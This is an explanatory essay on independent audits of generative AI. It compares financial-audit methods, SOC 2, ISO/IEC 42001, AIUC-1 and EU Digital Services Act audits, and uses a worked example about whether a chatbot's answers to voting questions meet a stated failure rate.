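# Independent audits of generative AI and the problem of outputs that change with every prompt

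## What an independent AI audit is and why generated answers are hard to audit

An independent audit is a check by outsiders on an organisation, or on something it makes or claims. The auditors compare what they find with a stated standard and report a conclusion that others can rely on. Investors depend on audits of company accounts, and European Union law requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly audit that covers, among other things, how they moderate content. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images on request, is a newer subject for audits and a hard one to audit. A chatbot has no fixed stock of answers to inspect, because it writes each answer when somebody asks.

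Interest in such audits has grown quickly. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes independent auditors as an emerging part of plans to rein in the most capable systems, which are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. The companies' published safety frameworks still sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

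A third-party audit is a systematic check against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor deploys the system, ending in a reported conclusion. The auditee is the company whose system, claims or practices the auditor examines. Most definitions in the field are close to this one, but they differ on how much the auditor should see. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author of the book *Auditing AI* (2026), explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that AI auditors typically work from outside, without the company's consent or cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition. The definition used here covers both approaches because it specifies who does the checking and against what criteria, but not how much access the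 auditor has.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants have defined such a check in the most detail. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021), which writes international standards for them, lists five elements: a relationship between three parties (the auditor, whoever is responsible for what is audited, and the users of the result), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and reports a conclusion. The audit has an effect only if someone acts on the report, which the auditor cannot guarantee.

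An early case from the airline industry has all of these in rough form. In 1960, American Airlines developed SABRE, a booking system for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". Metaxa counts this among the earliest known audits of an AI system. The evidence was good enough to persuade a regulator to act. The criterion was weaker, since the board banned display bias only after its investigation. The rivals had not built SABRE, but they had an obvious stake in the result.

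The audit criterion is the standard the auditor judges against, which may be a legal duty, a technical standard or the company's own claim. The IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations do not qualify, so "Our chatbot is safe" cannot serve as a criterion until someone defines what would count as unsafe.

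The auditor uses the evidence to form an audit opinion, which may be favourable, favourable with reservations, unfavourable, or a refusal to conclude. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the report presenting this opinion also state the scope of the work, the reasoning, how much confidence the work supports, and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. They include these conditions because AI systems change so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

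*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that an audit only produces information, which regulators, customers or the public must then understand and act on. The IAASB's framework requires only that a report have intended users, who may include the auditee but must also include someone else. Follow-up on AI audits is often weak. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher and auditor Deb Raji named the weak accountability of audited parties as one of the main obstacles to her work.

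### Internal review, evaluation, red-teaming and certification

Several activities resemble a third-party audit, and companies and journalists often use the words interchangeably.

In an internal review, a company checks itself. Typically, an in-house audit team inspects source code, training data and model quality before a product is released. The team has access to nearly everything, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the public and other outsiders do not see internal audits as independent. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adds that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business.

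*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluators on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). Taken literally, this would make an ordinary accounting firm a second party, since the company it audits hires and pays it. Being paid by the audited company does threaten an auditor's independence, but that is a separate issue from whether the auditor helped make the product.

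An evaluation tests what a model does or can do. TruthfulQA, for instance, uses 817 questions from 38 fields, including healthcare and politics, to produce a percentage score for how truthful a model's answers are. The score may be useful evidence, but by itself it cannot show whether the company met a legal duty or kept a promise, because nobody has connected it to a criterion. Outsiders can also contribute evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own body, separates confirmatory assessments, which examine whether the developer's tests support its conclusions, from assessments that apply independent methods.

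Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. OpenAI runs a Red Teaming Network of outside experts who look for new risks and stress-test its systems. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main objective of existing practice is coverage, which means identifying all the ways a system could do harm. Red-teaming is therefore better suited to finding failures than to measuring how common they are. Twenty successful attacks by skilled testers show that the failures are possible, but not whether an ordinary user would encounter one every day or never.

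Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a predefined standard. The website The State of AI gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard for which a certification body issues the certificate and a national accreditation body accredits the certification body. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, but Mökander and colleagues distinguish the two because certification also needs settled standards and institutions to protect the integrity of the process. No such standards exist yet for most of what people want to know about chatbots.

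Even specialists use the term "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for work that also covers the organisation's processes.

### How a model writes an answer

The question a user types is the prompt. Before the model receives it, the operator's software usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. In a chatbot for the general public, these instructions might set the tone, rule out some topics, or require the model to point people to official websites.

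The model takes in all this text and computes a score, called a logit, for every piece of text that could come next. A piece is a word or part of a word, and a model has many thousands of them. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and add up to one. The software then draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

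Suppose the answer so far reads "You must register by October", and the correct date is the 5th. To use made-up figures, the model might give "5" a probability of 97 per cent and "15" a probability of 2 per cent, with the rest spread over other continuations. Most people who ask will get the right date, but occasionally the model will pick "15". Since each new piece of text depends on what came before it, the rest of the answer may then explain, fluently and in detail, how to register on the 15th.

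Mökander and colleagues describe language models as generating "the most likely" sequences of words. This fits how developers train them, but a chatbot in use commonly selects each word at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. This random selection is one of several reasons the same question can get different answers.

An accountant does not face this problem. The company must hand over its ledger, which exists before the audit begins and has a finite number of entries. An entry that reads 400 euros today will read the same tomorrow. A social media post is harder to audit because two people may disagree about whether it breaks a rule. But the post is stored, so an auditor can retrieve it along with the platform's decision about it, and a second auditor can look at the same post to check the first one's judgment.

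Chatbot companies do hold something similar: logs of past conversations. These logs are valuable evidence when an auditor can get them, but they don't show what answer a voter will receive tomorrow. Auditors also cannot test everything in advance, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is nearly limitless. For this reason, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, consider comprehensive protection ahead of time infeasible.

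An audit is still possible under the IAASB framework, which accepts a subject matter only if the auditor can identify it and measure it consistently. The framework covers more than finished records. Its examples include the effectiveness of an internal process and the capacity of a facility. Engineers can infer a power station's capacity from measurements under stated conditions, without observing every possible day of operation. Like capacity, a chatbot's tendency to answer wrongly is a property that an auditor can study, provided that someone first specifies the questions, product version and period the claim covers.

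### A claim about voting answers

Suppose a company states that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its chatbot's answers to questions about voting give wrong instructions. An outsider must check the claim.

The criterion here is the company's own statement. The failure rate is the share of answers that break the criterion across a defined population of prompts. For evidence, the auditor needs a set of answers and a grader, the person or model that decides whether each answer is wrong. The report's users might be election officials who must decide whether to warn voters about the chatbot.

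Answers about voting are fairly easy to audit because auditors can check them against election law. Whether an answer is fair, or amounts to disinformation, is far more open to dispute. Metaxa's group also used law as a reference when it compiled the abortion laws of the US states and compared thousands of chatbot responses with them.

Even so, the claim is less precise than it seems. "Where do I vote?" clearly belongs to the population, but "Is it worth voting in my district?" may not. An answer can give the right deadline but omit the identity document a voter must bring. A chatbot that declined every question about voting would satisfy the company's statement without helping anyone, because it would give no wrong instructions. The auditor has to settle such points in writing before collecting any answers. Otherwise the company could dispute the definitions after seeing the result.

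### Governance, model and application

A wrong voting instruction can come from several places, so auditors look at more than the answers. Mökander and colleagues divided the work of auditing into three layers in 2023, and Diakopoulos was still using that division in November 2026.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor checks whether the company's procedures and quality management are adequate, creates a record of how the model was developed, and identifies who is responsible for what. In the voting example, the auditor would ask who updates the chatbot when a state moves a deadline and what happens after a user reports an error. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents and interviews, so this layer requires the widest access.

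A model audit examines the underlying model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected prompts, its truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data from it. People who build on the model can use these tests to learn its limits. But the tests could not settle the voting claim, because one state's rules for absentee ballots are a highly specialised domain and, as Mökander and colleagues point out, a strong score on TruthfulQA does not imply that a model will be truthful in such a domain.

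An application audit examines the product that people use, including the system prompt and any filters around the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and consistent with what the model's developer intended, and they assess how its outputs affect users. The voting claim belongs to this layer because it concerns the answers that users receive. Mökander and colleagues want application audits to continue after release. This matters for elections because an answer that was right in the spring can be wrong by November even if the software hasn't changed.

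Auditing the other two layers is useful even when the claim is about the application. Mökander and colleagues argue that some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are best dealt with upstream, and that audits of different layers inform each other. An application auditor can use the limits found in a model audit to decide where to look, and the developer can use logs from the application to decide what to fix. Brundage and colleagues warn of the "abstraction error" of examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. A low failure rate in one month is weak grounds for trust if nobody at the company is responsible for handling the next change in election law.

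The scheme depends on the cooperation of the companies at each layer, a practical weakness its designers acknowledge. The layers may belong to different companies. If the voting chatbot runs on a model licensed from another developer, the chatbot company can open its own system prompt and logs to the auditor but may have no right to open the model.

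## How a financial audit reaches its opinion and which steps carry over

A company's accounts may summarise millions of transactions, too many for its auditors to check. Instead, they work out where a serious error is most likely, find out whether the company would have caught it, and examine a selection of entries. An auditor could follow much the same plan to check a chatbot company's claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its voting answers give wrong instructions. But parts of the plan depend on features of bookkeeping that a chatbot doesn't have.

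### What the company asserts and which errors matter

A financial audit starts from management's assertions, the claims that managers make when they publish accounts. An entry such as "Owed by customers: $1 million" implies that the customers exist, that the list of debts is complete, that the company has the right to collect them, and that they are worth the stated amount. Auditors separate these claims because each needs its own evidence. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, gives the example that asking customers to confirm what they owe will not reveal a debt that the company never recorded.

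The voting claim can be split in the same way. It implies that the answers the company counted came from the product the public uses, that the company marked them correctly, and that the count covered all questions about voting. Suppose the company used software to pick out the voting questions from its logs, and the software missed most of those in Spanish. An auditor who rechecked every answer in the company's file would not see the missing Spanish questions.

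The auditor next assesses risk by studying the business and asking where an important error could arise, and why. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the standard on audit risk, includes among its examples a shortage of capital and a declining industry, either of which may tempt managers to manipulate the figures. A chatbot company bidding for a contract with election offices has a similar motive. Other risks come from the subject itself, such as a court moving a deadline in October or a state having unusual rules on voting after a criminal conviction.

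The auditor also has to set materiality, the size or kind of error that would matter to those who rely on the audit. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. Auditors turn this into an amount of money, and many start from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. A smaller error can still be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit. For each account, the auditor then sets a "tolerable misstatement", the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong, allowing for errors in other accounts.

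The voting claim's threshold is 1 in 1,000, so if the chatbot answers two million questions before an election, the claim allows almost 2,000 wrong answers. These might change little if they were scattered across the country, but the same number could affect a local result if they all gave voters in one county the wrong closing time for the polls. An auditor working for election officials would therefore need a second threshold for errors concentrated in one place, and a rule on whether a wrong telephone number counts as much as a wrong deadline.

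### The audit risk model

To decide how much testing to do, auditors use the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk of giving a favourable opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards, called controls, fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

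The auditor can assess the first two risks but cannot change them during the audit, because they belong to the company. Detection risk depends on the auditor's own work, so the useful form of the equation is

detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk).

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100 per cent, and judges that the controls would catch a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 50 per cent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10 per cent. If the controls caught no material errors, control risk would be 100 per cent and the limit would fall to 5 per cent, so the auditor would have to test more.

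The PCAOB further splits detection risk into the risk that broad checks miss the error and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. A broad check might compare this year's sales with the number of goods shipped. If that check would miss half of all material errors, the item tests in the example can have a risk of 20 per cent instead of 10, because the combined risk is still 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. For the chatbot, an auditor could compare the claimed failure rate with the number of user complaints.

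The 5 per cent in the model is a limit on the share of all audits that end in an undeserved favourable opinion. The share of favourable opinions that are undeserved is usually higher. Imagine 100 audits with the risks in the example. In 50 of them a material error gets past the controls, and the auditors miss it in 5. Even if they correctly approve the other 50 sets of accounts, 5 of their 55 favourable opinions are wrong, which is about 9 per cent.

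In the voting case, the material error would be a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more. Suppose the auditor assumes that the model alone would fail at least that often, and the company has added software that checks every date in an answer against a table of official deadlines. If the auditor inspects this safeguard and gives it an even chance of keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000, the 10 per cent figure applies again, so the tests of answers may have at most a 10 per cent chance of passing a chatbot that does not meet the claim. If the company refuses to let the auditor inspect the safeguard, the auditor has no grounds for setting control risk below 100 per cent and must test the answers more heavily.

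The numbers are much less certain for a chatbot than for a payroll system. Even for accounts, the PCAOB does not present the audit risk model as a complete formula, and it describes the inputs as matters of judgment. Financial auditors at least have long experience of how often a payment control fails. Multiplying the factors also works only if each one describes the errors that got past the earlier stages. A company might build its chatbot, its output filter and its grader on the same language model. If that model learned an old deadline, the filter and the grader may both pass the wrong date. A grader that misses 10 per cent of ordinary errors could miss nearly all errors of this kind.

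### Testing the controls and the items

A test of controls checks whether people and software follow a prescribed procedure. If company policy requires a manager to approve every payment, the auditor selects some payments and looks for the approvals. In an example in AS 2315, the auditor can tolerate missing approvals in up to 5 per cent of cases. A sample of 60 with none missing is good enough, but two or more would be too many. A payment without an approval may still be correct, so the rate of broken procedures is normally higher than the rate of errors in the accounts.

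This step carries over well. Suppose the chatbot company requires an employee to update the table of deadlines within a day of any change in election law. The auditor can select several changes and check the date of each update. The list of changes should come from the states' official notices, because the company's own list will leave out any change that its staff overlooked. Under the PCAOB's rules, a selected item that the auditor cannot examine ordinarily counts as a deviation. If auditors applied that rule here, a company could not improve its result by losing records.

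In tests of details, the auditor checks individual items, for example by comparing a recorded sale with the invoice, the delivery note and the payment, then projects the misstatement found in the sample to the whole population. In another PCAOB example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, which gives a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is one twentieth of the population, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable misstatement and allows for the chance that the actual misstatement is larger than the sample suggests.

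For the chatbot, the items are answers, and the auditor compares them with election law. The projection works in the same way, but the samples must be far larger, because a chatbot that gave wrong instructions five times as often as its maker claimed would still answer 60 questions without a mistake about three times in four. Financial auditors also examine every item large enough that an error in it could be material by itself. An auditor of voting answers could likewise test each of the few questions that matter most, such as the registration deadline and the required identity documents in every state, and sample the rest.

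Collecting more answers from a chatbot does not reduce every risk of error. A financial auditor may examine a false invoice and fail to recognise it, which the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk. Similarly, a grader who doesn't know a state's rule on student voters may misjudge answers about it, however many there are. The cause of an error also matters. A financial auditor who discovers fraud must reconsider the rest of the audit, and it would be reasonable for an AI auditor to do the same after finding that a company had trained its chatbot on the auditor's questions.

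### The opinion and the assurance behind it

The auditor adds up the known and projected errors, weighs them against materiality, and issues an unqualified, qualified or adverse opinion, or a disclaimer. In an unqualified opinion on the voting claim, the auditor would conclude that the company's statement is right in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor might accept the statement for every state except one, and in an adverse opinion would reject it. The auditor would issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion, if the company withheld evidence needed to reach any conclusion.

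The strength of a favourable conclusion depends on the work behind it. Audits of accounts provide reasonable assurance. The auditor gathers enough suitable evidence to reduce audit risk to an appropriately low level, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the statement is fairly presented." This assurance is high but not a guarantee, and auditors have given favourable opinions on accounts that later proved false, including Enron's.

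Limited assurance requires less evidence, and the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong. Much of the work is typically asking staff questions and making broad comparisons of figures. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." Companies often buy limited assurance for half-year accounts and sustainability reports.

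ISAE 3000, issued by the IAASB, is the main international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. It covers both reasonable and limited assurance, and accountants use it for subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions. They must first judge whether the criteria for measuring the subject are suitable. Under the standard, a company could measure how often its chatbot answers voting questions wrongly and have an accountant check the measurement, or the accountant could do the measuring. The standard does not specify what counts as a wrong answer or how many answers to collect.

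Limited assurance could mislead people more easily about a chatbot than about accounts. An auditor who conducts a few interviews and asks a few dozen questions won't find rare errors, so the auditor could truthfully report that no problem came to their attention with almost any decent chatbot, including one that doesn't meet the 1 in 1,000 claim. Election officials who received such a report would need to know how many answers the auditor had examined.

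### What bookkeeping has and a chatbot lacks

Financial auditors work with widely accepted accounting rules. Accounts contain many estimates, so two auditors may disagree about whether a loan will be repaid, but both will consult the same rule on how to record it. *The trust problem with AI*, from the Chartered Professional Accountants of British Columbia (CPABC), acknowledges that "clear and consistent criteria" for AI are still emerging. When an AI answers a question about voting with "bring some ID", someone can check the answer against election law but must still decide whether it is wrong or merely vague.

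Accounts also use double entry, which means a bookkeeper records each transaction at least twice. For example, a $400 purchase of paper adds $400 to office costs and takes $400 from cash. If somebody changes only one side, the totals no longer agree. The cash side must also match the bank's records, which the company does not control. A chatbot's answer has no matching entry that would reveal a wrong date, so the auditor has to compare each answer with an outside source. Asking the question again is a poor substitute because the chatbot may repeat the mistake.

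Finally, accounts cover a closed period. When the auditor arrives in February to examine the year to 31 December, nobody can make another sale in that year. The auditor of a chatbot can also work on a closed period by examining only the logged answers from October. The auditor could then conclude, for example, that "fewer than 1 in 1,000 voting answers in October were wrong", which stays true whatever the company does to the model later. This is useful for deciding whether the company kept its promise in October, but not for telling a voter what to expect in November.

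### Auditing the safeguards instead of the answers

Because of these gaps, an auditor may be tempted to examine only the company's processes, which are steadier than the answers. These include how the company tests new versions, monitors answers, handles complaints and corrects errors. Large accounting firms already sell work of this kind. PwC UK (2025), for example, launched a service that includes formal independent assurance over a client's AI controls.

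The closest model is SOC 2, a type of report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created to cover the controls of companies that handle other firms' data. The auditor judges the controls against criteria for security and, if the client chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which the software vendor Fini gives as six to twelve months.

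For the voting chatbot, a Type 1 report dated 1 September could establish that the company had a sensible procedure for updating deadlines on that day, even if the procedure was only a week old. For a Type 2 report covering March to August, the auditor would select changes in the law from those months and check whether staff made the updates on time. Both reports cover the procedure, and neither would give a failure rate for the chatbot's answers unless the auditor tested those too.

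The AICPA is taking comments on new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). It is also revising the professional standards behind SOC 2 reports to strengthen their provisions on evidence and risk assessment, as Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) describes. None of those revisions was final in late August.

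ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is more directly about AI. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to govern its use or development of AI. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself internally and correct what goes wrong. Outside bodies certify companies against the standard, normally for three years with yearly checks. ANAB, a US organisation that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for this work in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. The standard sets no maximum failure rate. A chatbot company that identified wrong answers about voting as a risk and assigned someone to manage them could hold a certificate whether 1 in 1,000 answers was wrong or 1 in 50.

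Auditors have good reason to examine controls. A procedure for approving new versions can stay the same for a year while the company replaces the model three times, and it produces records that an auditor can read. Controls also affect future answers. If staff reliably correct the table of deadlines within a day, the auditor has a reason to expect better answers next month, which a sample of last month's answers cannot provide by itself. An audit of controls may also be easier to negotiate. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, raises the idea of independent assurance over AI controls at a time when developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software.

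A sound procedure can still yield bad answers. Suppose the company's rules require a safety team to run 500 test questions and sign a form before each release. The auditor finds every form signed and every test complete, so the control worked as designed. But none of the 500 questions concerns students who live away from home, and the chatbot regularly tells them to register in the wrong state. Accounting controls prevent errors more directly. If a payment cannot leave the bank without a matching invoice and two approvals, many kinds of false payment become impossible. The auditor can learn how much a filter or a release test reduces wrong answers only by looking at answers.

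Under PCAOB standards, financial auditors must perform some tests of the figures themselves for every significant account, even when the controls look excellent. Those who want to audit an AI company's safeguards instead of its answers are therefore borrowing only half of the method. The audit risk model can include both, because tests of controls support a lower control risk and tests of answers limit detection risk.

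### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

A new offering from accountants combines the two kinds of test. On 19 October 2026, the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Agents carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund, as well as answering questions. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, the company's own standard, and includes quarterly retesting of the agent. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

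AIUC-1 already existed without the SOC 2 part. Fin, a company that holds the certificate, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. The process begins with a decision on scope, followed by evidence collection, technical tests and a final report. AIUC issues the certificate and runs the technical tests, which put the agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. An audit firm such as Schellman collects the evidence on controls and writes the detailed report. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its own agents certified and describes this as holding itself to the standard it recommends to others.

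CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for both safeguards and tests of behaviour. A company must monitor its AI systems and have an alert that flags high-risk outputs for human review. It must appoint a third party at least every three months to test for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. If the voting chatbot went through this process, the auditor could check whether the alert existed, and the tester could check whether wrong voting instructions triggered it.

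Even so, the certificate would not settle the voting claim. Adversarial scenarios have the same limit as red-teaming, so to estimate a failure rate the tester would have to add questions like those voters ask, in realistic proportions. Scope is another difficulty, because a company could certify its customer-service agent and leave the voting chatbot out. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of Schellman warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. She has a commercial interest, since her firm sells these audits, but the warning applies to her own product too.

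The joint offering is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents make fewer mistakes in use. But its design suits generative AI better than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 alone, because someone outside the company keeps testing what the product does.

### How long an opinion stays valid

An opinion on last year's accounts remains valid when the new year begins, because last year's transactions don't change, but it becomes less informative over time. SOC 2 reports have the same problem. When a report's period ended in August and a customer asks in November, the company often writes a "bridge letter" stating that its controls have not materially changed, which no auditor has checked.

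An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months if the technical tests take place at least every three months. Suppose a tester examines a voting chatbot on 1 August and again on 1 November, and the company switches to a new model on 2 August. Nearly everyone who asks about registering for a November election will get answers from a version that no outsider has tested, while the certificate still appears valid. Sensiba adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter. This keeps the tests current, but two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements.

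Brundage and colleagues propose tying a finding's validity to events as well as dates. It would lapse automatically when any important condition stated in the report no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes such as new releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing things such as the system's behaviour and configuration.

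Financial auditing has a useful precedent for deciding what counts as a change. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, an auditor who has tested an automated control can rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the company keeps good control over changes to its software. This rule could cover simple software that compares a date with an official table. It is harder to apply to a filter that is itself a language model, because the filter's failures depend on how people phrase their questions. Its performance can get worse when the questions change, even if the filter stays the same.

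For the voting chatbot, the triggers for new audit work should depend on which evidence a change undermines. When the company replaces the underlying model, rewrites the system prompt or changes the filter, the auditor should retest the answers but would not have to repeat the interviews about who handles complaints. If the company dissolved the team that updates deadlines, the evidence about controls would lapse first, and the answers might stay correct until the law next changed. Some triggers arise outside the company. When a court moves a deadline, for example, the auditor should retest the affected questions.

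All this depends on someone noticing the change. If the chatbot runs on another developer's model, its operator may need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of updates. The opinion should name the version it covers. The auditor should also keep a public record of whether the opinion is still in force, because election officials who downloaded the report in August have no other way to learn that the opinion lapsed in September.

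## How content moderation is audited in the EU and what the audits have found

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2023, these rules have required a yearly audit of how each service deals with illegal and harmful content. The auditors face some of the same difficulties as auditors of chatbots. The material changes constantly, people disagree about what breaks a rule, and algorithms decide much of what users see. Auditors have completed two rounds of audits, and reports from a third are now appearing. From January 2027, the same rules will apply to ChatGPT.

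### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the company, which must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year under Article 34. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being. The company must consider how its algorithms, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data affect these risks. It must also assess them before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.

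Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether the company complied with the DSA's full list of duties, from complaint handling to advertising, and with any voluntary codes of conduct it has signed (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The company commissions and pays for the audit, and it must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations. The company then has a month to adopt a formal reply, in which it accepts the recommendations or gives reasons for refusing them. It must publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit report. Most of these documents come out around the end of November.

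Suppose a false post tells voters in one region that the polls close two hours early. A DSA auditor checks whether the platform had identified false voting information as a risk, what it did about that risk, whether users could report the post, and whether the platform answered them in time. The auditor does not have to find the post itself. A platform could do all this properly and still leave the post up for a day. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) warns that the reports do not address whether companies keep users safe.

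### What the audit rules require

The European Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which borrows heavily from accounting. It uses the audit risk model, which consists of inherent, control and detection risk. It also requires reasonable assurance, and Deloitte, itself a DSA auditor, noted that this requirement was unchanged in the final rules. For each obligation, the auditor must state the audit criteria and a materiality threshold.

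The regulation defines a test broadly, as a measurement, experiment or other check, including checks of algorithmic systems. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, auditors must always analyse evidence of the company's compliance, including evidence about its algorithms, but they have to run tests only if they still have "reasonable doubts". Outside information, such as a regulator's report, can raise these doubts.

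Samples must be representative and account for differences between regions and languages. The auditor must choose their size and the sampling method to reduce detection risk, and justify both in the report. The regulation sets no minimum sample size or maximum failure rate. Its general standard is that evidence should be relevant, sufficient and reliable, which leaves much to the auditor's judgment.

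Auditors have used that freedom in different ways. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, typically sampled 25 items from sets of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. Deloitte's audit of the clothing retailer Zalando included a test of 16 notices, the messages people send to report illegal content. KPMG linked the size of its random samples to risk but gave less detail than EY. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for setting sample sizes without saying which ones.

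Samples this small are common in tests of controls, but they can easily miss occasional failures. If a platform answered one notice in twenty too late, a random sample of 25 would contain no late answers about 28 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). Such samples are also too small to measure how much of the content reaching users is harmful, because that share is usually far smaller than one in twenty.

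### Prevalence

Platforms that want to measure this use prevalence, the share of views that fall on content that breaks the rules:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

A company estimates prevalence by drawing a random sample of views and having people judge the content that was on the screen. If 6 of 10,000 sampled views were of violating posts, the estimated prevalence is 0.06 per cent. The company counts views instead of posts because a post does more harm when more people see it. A post that gives a false closing time for the polls counts 200,000 times if it has 200,000 views.

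Snapchat takes random samples every day to measure its Policy Violating Prevalence, a method Sekwenz and colleagues consider the best in the first risk assessments. Its reported margin of error of 5 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what the percentage refers to, because a margin of five percentage points would be useless for a rate below 1 per cent. YouTube also has people review random samples to estimate how many violations its automated systems miss. It calls the samples "statistically significant" but doesn't disclose their size.

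A low prevalence can also mislead. If a platform stopped banning false claims about voting, its prevalence would fall immediately, even though users would see the same posts as before. An EU-wide average may hide a much worse result in a small country whose language few moderators speak.

Accountants were checking figures like these before the DSA required audits. Meta hired EY to examine the enforcement figures it had published for the last quarter of 2021. In 2022, EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated, in all material respects, according to Meta's own criteria. This gave outsiders a reason to trust Meta's counting and record-keeping, but it was not evidence that Meta's rules were any good. An auditor could check a chatbot company's claim about its answers to voting questions in the same way, with the same limitation.

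### Sampling before and after moderation

The result also depends on when the auditor takes the sample. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of what users upload, taken before the platform moderates it, from samples of what remains afterwards.

A hypothetical platform receives a million posts in a week, of which 10,000 break the rules. Its filter removes 9,000 of these, along with 2,000 harmless posts by mistake. In a sample taken after moderation, about 1 post in 1,000 is a violation, which fairly represents what users can find on the platform. But the auditor cannot see how many violations people attempted, or any of the 2,000 mistakes, because the removed posts are not in the sample. An auditor who instead samples the uploads and matches them with the platform's decisions would find that the filter catches 90 per cent of violations and that about 18 per cent of its removals are wrong.

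Only the platform can supply the first kind of sample. Outside researchers usually have to work with posts that are still public, and these keep disappearing. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which the share of posts still available fell by about 2 per cent a month over the first year and a half. Researchers who start collecting after an election will therefore miss some of what voters saw.

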